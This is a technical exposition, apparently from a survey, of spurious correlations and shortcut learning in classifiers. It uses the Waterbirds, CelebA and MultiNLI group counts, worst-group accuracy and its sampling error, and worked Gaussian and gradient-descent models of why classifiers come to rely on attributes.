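A group is *aligned* if B is above 1 and *conflicting* if B is below 1. By Bayes' rule, B also equals P(y | a) / P(y), so it measures how much the attribute raises or lowers the probability of the label.

The last definition uses the best rule for predicting the label from the attribute alone, which is to predict the most common label for each attribute value. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call the examples this rule classifies correctly the *shortcut group* and the rest the *leftover group*.

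The table applies these definitions to the three benchmarks, using training counts from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). Waterbirds has 4,795 training examples, CelebA has 162,770 and MultiNLI has 206,175.

| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share | Ratio B | Attribute-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 1.28 | right |
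| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0.19 | wrong |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0.07 | wrong |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 3.67 | right |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 0.89 | right |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 1.15 | right |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 1.62 | wrong |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 0.14 | wrong |
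| MultiNLI | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 2.28 | right |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 0.90 | wrong |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 0.31 | wrong |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 1.05 | right |
| MultiNLI | Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 0.41 | wrong |
| MultiNLI | Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 1.05 | wrong |

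The definitions agree in Waterbirds. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the two smallest groups, the background conflicts with the label in both, and a rule that predicts the label from the background misclassifies both.

In CelebA, non-blond women are the largest group, yet they conflict with the correlation between hair colour and gender. If hair colour and gender were independent, with the same totals for each, there would be 80,419 non-blond women, which is 8,790 more than the actual number. Blond men fall short by the same 8,790, from an expected 10,177. The shortfalls are equal because, with fixed totals, one fewer non-blond woman means one more blond woman and therefore one fewer blond man. So a correlation between a two-valued label and a two-valued attribute always produces two conflicting groups, however large they are. Here the shortfall is 11% of the expected number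 of non-blond women but 86% of the expected number of blond men.

The attribute-only rule gives a different pair of groups. In the training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, so the most accurate rule based on gender alone predicts "not blond" for everyone. It is wrong about all 22,880 blond women, even though they are the most strongly aligned group in the dataset.

The ratio and the rule differ because the ratio B compares P(y | a) with P(y), while the rule compares it with the probability of the other label given a. Blond hair appears in 14.9% of all photographs and 24.2% of photographs of women, so B is above 1, but 24.2% is still less than half. When the two labels are equally common, B is above 1 exactly when P(y | a) is above one half, so the two definitions always agree.

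In MultiNLI, entailments and neutral pairs with a negation word are disadvantaged under every definition. Contradictions without a negation word are conflicting, and the rule gets them wrong, but they make up more than a quarter of the data. Neutral pairs without negation are slightly aligned, but the rule gets all 66,630 of them wrong because entailments without negation outnumber them by 746. A slightly different sample could have reversed which of these two groups the rule gets wrong.

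Authors do not always define majority and minority groups the same way. Jo and colleagues name blond men as the minority group in CelebA, but when they build a reference set from conflicting groups, they include non-blond women too. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) defines the minority as the examples for which the spurious feature is "incorrect". Whether non-blond women fit this definition depends on whether being a woman is taken to predict "blond" or only to make it more likely. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) calls a group the majority if its attribute appears in most examples of its class. By this definition, non-blond women are a majority group, since they are 51.7% of the non-blond people, and contradictions with negation are a minority group, even though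 negation is a cue for contradiction.

The definitions suit different purposes. The count is useful for judging how much a model can learn about a group and how precisely anyone can measure the model's accuracy on that group. The ratio shows which errors the shortcut makes more likely. A model that treats "woman" as evidence of blond hair will tend to mistake non-blond women for blond more often than it does non-blond men, though with 71,629 examples of non-blond women it may rarely do so. The attribute-only rule identifies the examples that a model would get wrong if it predicted the label from the attribute alone. Puli and colleagues use this rule on simulated data with two equally common labels, where it matches the ratio. In CelebA, blond hair is rare, so the rule mixes the effect of that rarity with the effect of the shortcut.

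### Measuring the strength of the correlation

Dharmasiri and colleagues summarise a dataset by its *bias level*, the largest value of B in any group. Calculated from the counts above, the bias level is 3.67 for Waterbirds, 2.28 for MultiNLI and 1.62 for CelebA.

These numbers are hard to compare across datasets because B depends on how common each label and attribute value is. In the earlier hypothetical sample with 95% matching pairs, the bias level is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, although the odds ratio is about the same as in Waterbirds. Waterbirds has the higher bias level because few of its images have water backgrounds.

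Odds ratios even reverse the order of the other two datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the odds of being blond are 15.4 times as high for women as for men. In MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 7.4 times as high with a negation word as without one. This problem affects Dharmasiri and colleagues' comparisons less, because they mostly use the bias level to compare subsets of the same dataset and they balance the classes as far as they can.

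### Relative and absolute size

A group can be small as a share of the data or small in number. Blond men are a smaller share of CelebA (0.9%) than waterbirds on land are of Waterbirds (1.2%), but there are 25 times as many blond men.

A group's share of the training data determines how much it counts in the average loss that ERM minimises. A model that gets every waterbird on land wrong loses only 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy. The number of images in a group limits how much variety the model sees. The 56 images of waterbirds on land can't cover many species, poses and kinds of forest, so what a model learns from them may not carry over to new images. In one of the Waterbirds models of Sagawa and colleagues, accuracy on this group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on the training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group, the 3,498 landbirds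 on land. One of their training methods allows for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer tunes. This adds about C/7 for waterbirds on land and C/59 for landbirds on land.

Dharmasiri and colleagues trained classifiers on random subsets of Waterbirds of various sizes, which changed the number of examples in each group but kept the groups' shares about the same. They held the number of training steps fixed. As the subsets shrank, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random tenth of the dataset contains, on average, only five or six waterbirds on land. By contrast, a group that makes up 1% of ten million examples has 100,000 examples, so the main concern is its small weight in the average.

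### Spurious correlation and other kinds of imbalance

Small groups can exist without any correlation between label and attribute. Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of subpopulation shift, depending on what is uneven in the training data but not in the test data:

- *Spurious correlation*: the attribute goes with one label more than with others.
- *Attribute imbalance*: one attribute value is much rarer than another, whatever the label.
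- *Class imbalance*: one label is much rarer than another.
- *Attribute generalisation*: an attribute value is missing from the training data but appears in the test data.

They derive these from Bayes' rule. Write x_core for the core features and treat the picture as consisting of these and the attribute a. Then

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y).

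The left factor concerns only the core features, and Yang and colleagues assume that it is the same in training and testing. Spurious correlation and attribute imbalance change the middle factor, and class imbalance changes P(y). The middle factor equals 1 if the bird's body fully determines the label, so this formula, like the earlier one for biased sampling, explains a shortcut only where the core features leave some doubt about the label.

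When the label and the attribute each take two values, three numbers determine the proportions of all four groups. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) uses π, the share of examples with the positive label, and α₊ and α₋, the shares of positive and negative examples whose attribute matches their label. For Waterbirds, with waterbird as the positive label, these are 0.23, 0.95 and 0.95. For CelebA, with "blond" as the positive label and "woman" as the matching attribute, they are 0.15, 0.94 and 0.48.

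The classes are imbalanced when π is far from one half. Label and attribute are independent when α₊ + α₋ = 1, and the further the sum is from 1, the stronger the correlation. The sum is 1.90 for Waterbirds and 1.43 for CelebA. If α₊ is 0.9 and α₋ is 0.1, one attribute value appears in 90% of both classes, so the attribute is imbalanced but uncorrelated with the label. If α₊ is 1 and α₋ is 0, the other value never appears.

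Real datasets usually combine several kinds. Yang and colleagues measure correlation by *normalised mutual information*, which is 0 if label and attribute are independent and 1 if each determines the other. They measure imbalance by *normalised entropy*, which is 1 if all values are equally common and approaches 0 as one value takes over. Applied to the training counts, their formulas give:

| Dataset | Mutual information of label and attribute | Entropy of label | Entropy of attribute |
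|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

In Waterbirds, the label and attribute are strongly correlated, and both are moderately imbalanced. In CelebA, the label is more imbalanced than the attribute. In MultiNLI, the labels are balanced but negation words are rare.

Authors classify the same dataset differently. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) presents CelebA as a dataset for studying attribute imbalance, although 58% of its training photographs show women and 42% show men. The gender imbalance is severe only among blond people. Whether that counts as attribute imbalance depends on whether one uses Yang and colleagues' formal definition, which compares attribute values among examples with the same label, or their entropy measure, which is calculated from the attribute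 across the whole dataset.

Existing training methods help with some of these categories more than others. Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods, including ERM. Without recorded attributes, existing methods consistently improved on ERM's worst-group accuracy for spurious correlation and class imbalance. They helped little with attribute imbalance, and they tended to do worse than ERM when attribute values were missing.

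Later work supports the distinction. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reanalysed those results and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, an image dataset in which some combinations of label and attribute have no training images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new data. These methods failed on datasets whose groups came from a strong correlation between label and attribute, but not on another image dataset whose groups were its labels. A method that handles one kind of small group may therefore fail on another, and a score averaged over several benchmarks can hide this.

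### Averages when the test set has different proportions

Because the Waterbirds test set has balanced backgrounds, researchers usually weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data:

average accuracy = Σ (n(g) / n) × Acc(g),

where n(g) is the number of training examples in group g and n is the total.

The test set has 5,794 images, including 642 of waterbirds on each background, which leaves 2,255 of landbirds on each. (LaBonte and colleagues print 2,225, which does not add up to the total.) Suppose a model is right about 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. It classifies 86.8% of the test images correctly. If the groups are weighted by their shares of the training set, its average accuracy is 96.9%, because landbirds on water count for 3.8% of the total instead of 38.9%. The unweighted mean of the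 four group accuracies is 83.5%.

All three averages are correct, but they describe different populations. The "average accuracy" that two papers report on Waterbirds is comparable only if both use the same group weights. The worst-group accuracy is 60% in every case.

The difference between a model's average accuracies under two sets of group proportions, p and q, is Σ (q(g) − p(g)) Acc(g). *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves the corresponding result for average loss. The size of the change depends on how far the proportions move, how much accuracy differs between groups, and whether the shift is towards the harder groups. If a model is equally accurate on every group, changing the proportions does not affect its average accuracy.

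### Sampling error in the worst group

Worst-group accuracy often rests on very few test examples. If a group has m independent test examples and the model's true accuracy on it is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / m).

The smallest test group has 642 examples in Waterbirds, 886 in MultiNLI and 180 in CelebA, where it consists of blond men. Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% for one ERM model on CelebA. The standard error they report is 3.7 points, which matches the binomial formula for 180 examples, and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 55%. Two of their other training methods scored 83.3% and 88.9% on the same dataset, a difference of ten photographs.

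This is why they balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set. With the training proportions, the test set would have had about 68 waterbirds on land, and a measured accuracy of 60% on this group would have been uncertain by about 12 points either way. With 642 waterbirds on land, the uncertainty is about 4 points. For MultiNLI, they divided the existing data again and put 30% in the test set.

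Higher accuracies take fewer examples to measure precisely, but they still take hundreds. According to *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), measuring an accuracy of 95% to within two percentage points takes 480 test cases, and measuring it to within one point takes 1,840. A group the size of CelebA's blond men has far fewer test cases than either.

Many papers train the same model several times and report the spread of the scores. This spread measures how much the result depends on chance during training. It doesn't measure how much the result depends on the choice of test photographs, because every run is tested on the same 180 photographs of blond men.

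Taking the minimum also biases the estimate downward. Suppose a model is truly 90% accurate on each of four groups, with 180 test examples in each. By chance, some groups will score above 90% and some below, and the lowest score will be about 87.7% on average. With 16 such groups, it will be about 86%. Measured worst-group accuracy can therefore be lower on a dataset with more groups, even if the model is equally accurate on every group.

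*meval* (2025), a software tool for testing models on subgroups, reports a confidence interval with each score and lets the user exclude groups below a minimum size. Excluding small groups avoids meaningless scores but leaves the rarest cases unchecked. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) instead uses a different statistical method for small groups, because bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test data, are unreliable for extremely small groups.

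### Limits of the partition

One two-valued attribute gives a manageable number of groups, but photographs have many attributes. K labels and k two-valued attributes give K × 2^k groups. NICO++ has 60 labels and six attribute values, so its 62,657 training images are spread over 360 combinations, an average of 174 each. Joshi and colleagues built datasets with 8 and 16 groups and found that existing methods had more trouble closing the gap between average and worst-group accuracy when there were more groups.

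Some benchmarks avoid very small cells by letting groups overlap. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labeled "toxic" or "not toxic", and the attributes are mentions of eight identities, such as "female", "Muslim" or "black". A common version of the test has 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and label. A comment that mentions two identities belongs to two groups, and a comment that mentions none belongs to no group, so the groups do not partition the data. The counts that Jo and colleagues list for the 16 training groups add up to 148,304. Yang and colleagues give the same figure as the size of the training set, which actually has 269,038 comments. Another version has four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of the identities. LaBonte and colleagues use the four-group version and leave out scores from papers that use the 16-group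 version, because the two are not comparable.

Other datasets define groups by the attribute alone. FMoW, for example, contains satellite images labelled by land use, and its groups are regions of the world. This suits a developer who wants the model to work equally well in Africa and Europe. As Yang and colleagues note, when the attribute is a demographic group, improving performance on the worst group is a standard goal in fairness research. But such groups can hide a failure that depends on the label. If a model recognised 41% of blond men as blond and was right about 99% of other men, it would be right about 97.8% of men overall.

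The chosen attribute may also be the wrong one. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched MultiNLI for surface features, such as the word "never", that correlate with a label. It then used a language model to remove a feature from examples while keeping their meaning, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten features, the language model BERT relied on nine and a similar model, RoBERTa, on only six. Groups based on a feature that RoBERTa ignores would reveal little about its shortcuts. It is more serious to miss a feature that the model does rely on, because its accuracy may look even across the recorded groups while it fails on others.

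A closely related attribute can sometimes replace the right one when defining groups. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four attributes that were not part of the known shortcut: glasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Together with hair colour, these attributes defined 64 groups. They trained a model to do well on the worst of these groups, then tested it on the original four. Its worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using gender itself and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick worked because it is closely tied to gender, but someone had to suspect a link with gender to choose it.

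Label errors can also put examples in the wrong group, and a few errors matter a great deal when a group is small. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds is known to contain incorrect labels. If 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land were mislabelled as waterbirds, 35 landbirds would be in the group of 56 waterbirds on land. A model that correctly classified them as landbirds would lose accuracy on that group.

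Even with correct labels and the right attribute, the examples in a group differ. Jo and colleagues weighted training examples by how closely they resembled images from the conflicting groups. Among landbirds on water, the middle half of the weights ranged from 0.34 to 7.79, where 1 is the average for the whole dataset. A waterbird in front of both land and water got more weight than one on open water, although both belong to the same group. The partition classes every background as either water or land, but the images given to a model also show the shoreline.

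## Why the shortcut lowers average error when core features are noisy

When a bird is hard to identify from its body, a model that ignores the scenery will make more mistakes on pictures like those in the training set than one that uses it. Puli and colleagues distinguish this case from tasks where the core feature alone determines the label, as visible hair colour does in CelebA. When the core feature leaves some doubt, the best possible predictor for the training distribution uses the shortcut, and standard training targets that predictor. Models also learn shortcuts when the core feature is sufficient, but that requires a different explanation.

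### A worked example

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The core feature x is a number drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean y and variance 1. The attribute a is also +1 or −1. It matches the label 95% of the time and is independent of x once the label is fixed. In the bird example, y = +1 could mean a waterbird, a = +1 could mean a water background, and x could measure how much the bird's body looks like a waterbird's.

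The best prediction depends on how likely the evidence is under each label. The density of x is proportional to exp(−(x − y)²/2), so the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels is

−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x.

An attribute of +1 is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under the label +1 as under −1, and the reverse holds for an attribute of −1. This adds a ln 19. The labels are equally common, so nothing else enters the log-odds:

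ln [P(y = +1 | x, a) / P(y = −1 | x, a)] = 2x + a ln 19.

The predictor with the lowest average error outputs +1 whenever this sum is positive. Since ln 19 is about 2.94, the sum is positive for x above −1.47 when a = +1, and for x above 1.47 when a = −1.

Without the attribute, the cut-off would be 0 for every example. A positive example has a core feature x centred on 1, so the predictor misclassifies it when noise lowers x by more than 1. That happens with probability Φ(−1) = 15.9%, where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. The error rate is the same in all four groups.

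A classifier that uses the attribute gets an aligned example wrong only when noise exceeds 2.47 in the wrong direction, which happens 0.7% of the time. A conflicting positive example has a = −1, so its core feature must exceed 1.47 to be classified correctly, although the feature's mean is 1. The classifier gets such examples wrong with probability Φ(0.47), or 68%. The average error is 0.95 × 0.7% + 0.05 × 68%, about 4%.

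The table gives the expected number of errors among 10,000 examples.

| Predictor uses | 9,500 aligned examples | 500 conflicting examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 1,508 | 79 | 1,587 |
| Attribute only | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Both | 64 | 341 | 405 |

Adding the attribute to the core feature removes 1,444 errors on aligned examples and adds 262 on conflicting ones.

### Changing the match rate and the noise

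If the core feature x has standard deviation σ and the attribute a matches the label with probability ρ, the log-odds of the label become 2x/σ² + a ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The attribute therefore gets more weight relative to the core feature as σ or ρ increases.

| Match rate ρ | Noise σ | Error, core feature only | Average error, both | Aligned error, both | Conflicting error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
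| 50% | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 80% | 1 | 15.9% | 11.2% | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| 90% | 1 | 15.9% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 53.9% |
| 95% | 1 | 15.9% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 68.2% |
| 99% | 1 | 15.9% | 1.0% | 0.05% | 90.3% |
| 95% | 0.6 | 4.8% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 21.7% |
| 95% | 2 | 30.9% | 5.0% | 0.03% | 99.3% |

As the match rate ρ rises, the average error falls but the error on conflicting examples rises. The best predictor gets most conflicting examples wrong once ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) exceeds 2/σ². This threshold corresponds to a match rate of 88.1% when σ = 1 and 99.6% when σ = 0.6. When σ = 2, the core feature is so noisy that the best predictor almost always follows the attribute.

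*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* uses nearly the same data, with a match rate of 90% and about a thousand extra features of pure noise. At σ = 0.15, the core feature practically determined the label. Linear discriminant analysis, which models what each class looks like, put almost no weight on the attribute, even with only 16 training examples. At σ = 0.6, it lost its advantage over logistic regression and did worse on both the usual data and the minority groups. The method gives more weight to consistent features, which protected it from the shortcut only while the core feature was more consistent than the attribute.

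### The spurious-core information ratio

The example assumes that the model can read the attribute perfectly, but backgrounds can be blurred too. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, made both kinds of feature noisy. Each of their synthetic examples has 100 core features with mean y and variance σ²core, and 100 spurious features with mean a and variance σ²spu. The *spurious-core information ratio* is

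r = σ²core / σ²spu.

A high ratio means the attribute is easier to read from its features than the label is from the core features. In their standard setting, the core features have variance 100 and the spurious features have variance 1, so r = 100. The average of 100 core features is Gaussian with mean y and variance 1, like x in the worked example. The average of the spurious features has variance 0.01, so it reveals the attribute almost perfectly. Their match rate is 90%, so the best predictor for that distribution has the errors in the 90% row above.

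The match rate limits how much the spurious feature can add to the log-odds of the label, and the ratio r determines how close a typical reading comes to that limit. Suppose there is a single core feature with variance 1, the match rate is 95%, and the spurious feature equals 1, its mean when a = +1. This reading adds 2.94 to the log-odds when r = 100, 1.68 when r = 1, and only 0.02 when r = 0.01. No reading can add more than ln 19 ≈ 2.94, because the attribute disagrees with the label 5% of the time, even when the spurious feature reveals the attribute perfectly.

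The ratio can be high even when the best predictor does not need the shortcut. Variances of 0.01 for a single core feature and 0.0001 for a single spurious one give r = 100, but a predictor using only that core feature would almost never be wrong. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by holding σ²core fixed while they vary σ²spu. They use the ratio mainly to explain which examples large models memorise.

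### Evidence from noisy measurements

The same effect occurs when a model predicts a number instead of a class. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) considers a target that depends only on a true quantity, such as a student's knowledge. The model receives a noisy measurement of that quantity, such as an exam score, along with an attribute such as sex or race. The best linear predictor would ignore the attribute if the measurement were exact, but because it is noisy, the predictor uses the attribute to help estimate the true quantity, even with unlimited training data.

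Suppose the true quantity has variance 1 for each attribute value, and its means differ by 2. If the noise has variance v, Khani and Liang's formula gives the measurement a weight of 1/(1 + v) and the attribute a weight of 2v/(1 + v). At v = 0, the weights are 1 and 0. At v = 1, they are 0.5 and 1, so two students with the same score but different attribute values get predictions one point apart. On real data about crime rates and school grades, Khani and Liang also found that adding noise to the other features increased the attribute's weight where the two populations had different means.

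Using the attribute here stops the model from systematically underestimating one population, but makes it treat individuals with the same true knowledge differently. The model also adapts more slowly when the populations come to have equal means. A predictor without the attribute is then immediately unbiased between them, while one that uses it keeps a bias from the old data that shrinks roughly as 1/K after K equally large batches of new data.

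Much of a model's accuracy can come from such attributes. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When they matched test patients with and without fractures on age, sex, recent falls and other personal characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched them on hospital variables such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, no better than chance.

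Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a stronger fracture detector from another team. Its AUC was 0.99 on both random and balanced test sets. The contrast fits the worked example, in which the attribute adds little when the core feature is clear. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the second dataset had fewer recorded variables to balance.

### Covariance and regularisation

Limited data can also make an attribute useful. *Regularisation* adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, which keeps a model from fitting noise in the labels. Bombari and Mondelli's *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* analyses how the common *ridge* penalty, λ times the sum of squared weights, affects reliance on spurious features. In their data, the label depends only on the core features, plus random noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features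 but add no information about the label once the core features are known.

A model's reliance on the spurious part of an example can be measured by keeping that part, replacing the core part with one from an unrelated example, and computing the covariance C between the model's output and the original label. For a boat on blue water, this means swapping the boat for a random object and checking whether the output still favours "boat". If the model ignores the background, C is zero.

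Without a penalty on squared weights, and with more training examples than features, C is zero on average over the label noise. A moderate penalty makes it positive. For example, suppose one core and one spurious feature each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the same as for a two-valued attribute that matches the label 95% of the time. Putting a weight of 1 on the core feature alone gives a sum of squared weights of 1. Splitting that weight into 0.5 on each feature gives similar predictions with a sum of only 0.5, so the penalty is smaller.

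Let the true weights be 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. With plenty of data and a correlation of α, ridge regression gives the spurious feature the weight

αλ / ((1 + λ)² − α²).

For α = 0.9, this is 0 at λ = 0, 0.23 at λ = 0.1, 0.28 at λ = 1 and 0.07 at λ = 10, where the penalty has shrunk both weights. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, it is only 0.05. In the general result, the covariance between core and spurious features likewise limits C, as does the variation in the spurious features that the core features don't explain. The less unexplained variation there is, the more a model can rely on the spurious features. A model can also rely on them more when they vary mainly along a few directions. Bombari and Mondelli use this property to formalise the idea that a uniform blue background is "simple".

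A positive penalty gives the lowest error on new data from the same source, because it reduces the damage from label noise. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the best penalty lies in a range where C is still rising. A developer who tunes λ for ordinary test performance will therefore choose a model that relies somewhat on the spurious features. In experiments on photographs of boats and trucks, Bombari and Mondelli made the backgrounds harder to learn. Reliance on the backgrounds fell, but the error on similar photographs rose. When they instead paired objects and backgrounds at random, the error tended to increase with C. They also show that a very wide model with a random, untrained first layer behaves like ridge regression with a positive penalty, even if the developer sets none.

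*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives a small example of how a redundant feature can help. The target is 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. The model with the smallest weights that fits this example predicts 2z₁ and ignores z₂. If a spurious feature s = z₁ + 2z₂ is added, the smallest weights are 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, and the prediction z₁ + s equals the target. If s were z₁ − 2z₂ instead, the same procedure would predict 2z₁ − 2z₂, which is worse than ignoring z₂. Whether the feature helps depends on how it relates to parts of the input that are absent from the training data.

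### One classifier or several

If aligned and conflicting examples call for opposite uses of the background, one could train a separate classifier for each. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate the possible gain. They use a core feature with mean ±μc and a spurious feature with mean ±μs, both with variance 1. The classifier for aligned examples adds the spurious evidence to the core evidence, and the one for conflicting examples subtracts it. Each has an error of Φ(−√(μs² + μc²)). A single linear classifier has a worst-group error of at least Φ(−μc), which it reaches only by ignoring the spurious feature. The gap is

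Φ(−μc) − Φ(−√(μs² + μc²)).

For μs = 2 and μc = 1, the errors are 15.9% and 1.3%, a gap of 14.6 percentage points.

This gain assumes that each example is sent to the right classifier. But anyone who can see the background and knows that the bird conflicts with it already knows what kind of bird it is. In the Gaussian example, predicting from only the spurious feature and whether each case is aligned would give an error of just 2.3%.

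Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on correct routing, but they write that separate classifiers remove the gap. In their Gaussian model, no system that uses only the two features can remove it. If all four groups are equally common, the spurious feature carries no information about the label, and the lowest possible average error is 15.9%, so the worst group's error must be at least that high. Separate classifiers can still help on photographs if they make better use of core features than a single classifier does.

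### The population the model is meant for

By the same argument, no predictor in the worked example that uses only x and a can have a worst-group error below 15.9%. The core-only predictor achieves 15.9%, while the predictor with both features has the lowest average error on the training distribution. The choice between them depends on where people will use the model.

If the attribute matches the label in a share q of new examples, the predictor that uses both features has an average error of 0.7% × q + 68.2% × (1 − q). This is lower than the 15.9% error of the core feature alone when q is above about 77%. If label and attribute are independent (q = 50%), the error is 34%, more than twice that of the core feature alone.

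*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) derives a related result for squared error. Let h be a predictor, and let h̄ be its average over the spurious feature when the core feature is held fixed. If the spurious feature tells nothing more about the label in the new data, then

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The last term is the extra error from relying on the spurious feature. In the worked example, a picture with x = 0 gives no evidence about the bird, but the best predictor of y on the training data still outputs 0.9 or −0.9, depending on the background. With independent backgrounds, h̄ is 0, and the expected squared error at that point is 1.81 instead of 1.

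In these cases, the learning method has found a good predictor for the distribution that supplied its training data, and the problem is the mismatch between that sample and the intended use. If 95% of the birds that users photograph will also match their backgrounds, removing the background would raise the average error from 4% to 16%. But if the 95% came from biased sampling, the term a ln 19 reflects how someone collected the pictures.

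A mismatch can arise even when the patients and images stay the same. A doctor using a fracture model already knows the patient's age and whether they fell. If the model has inferred some of this from the X-ray, the doctor may count the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both the image and the patient data.

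## Why the shortcut persists when the core feature is sufficient

In CelebA, the visible hair determines the label, so a model that relied on hair colour alone could bring the training loss down to zero. Yet networks trained by ERM also use gender, and noise in the core feature can't explain this shortcut.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, reduced this puzzle to a dataset with four distinct points. The label y is +1 or −1, and the core feature c always equals y. The attribute a equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, so p is the match rate. A linear classifier with weights w and v computes

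wc + va

and predicts the sign of the result. An example's *margin* is this output multiplied by its label. It is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the example moves further from the decision boundary. Here the margin is w + v for aligned examples and w − v for conflicting ones.

Standard training uses *gradient descent*, which adjusts the weights in repeated small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. When a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly, gradient descent approaches the *max-margin* classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The size of the weights is their *norm*, the square root of the sum of their squares. For the four points, the max-margin classifier has w = 1 and v = 0. A nonzero v would lower the margin of one pair of groups, so w would have to grow to keep that margin at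 least 1. In theory, therefore, a linear classifier will end up ignoring the attribute, even one that matches the label 99% of the time.

### An early error that fades slowly

That prediction is for infinitely long training, and Nagarajan and colleagues worked out what happens before then. When both weights start at zero, every example has the same loss, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of the label times the feature. That average is 1 for the core feature and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for the attribute. At a match rate of p = 95%, the first step gives the attribute 90% as much weight as the core feature.

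For the exponential loss e^(−margin), which behaves much like the usual logistic loss, they solved the rest of the training exactly. After training time t, the weights are

w = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

v = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)].

For p = 0.95, these formulas give:

| Training time t | Core weight w | Attribute weight v | Ratio v/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
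| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The attribute's weight, v, rises throughout training towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.47, which is the best weight under this loss for a classifier that has only the attribute. Learning the core feature, with weight w, multiplies the loss on aligned and conflicting examples by the same factor, e^(−w), so v approaches the same limit more slowly. The attribute becomes relatively less important because w keeps growing, but w grows only with the logarithm of the training time t. The ratio v/w is therefore of order 1/ln t, and halving it requires roughly squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same rate for a wider class of tasks, with a factor that increases with p and is zero at p = 0.5.

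This classifier still gets all four points right, because w is always larger than v. It fails if the attribute is strong enough in new data to outweigh the core feature. At t = 100, the attribute would have to be 2.7 times as strong as in training.

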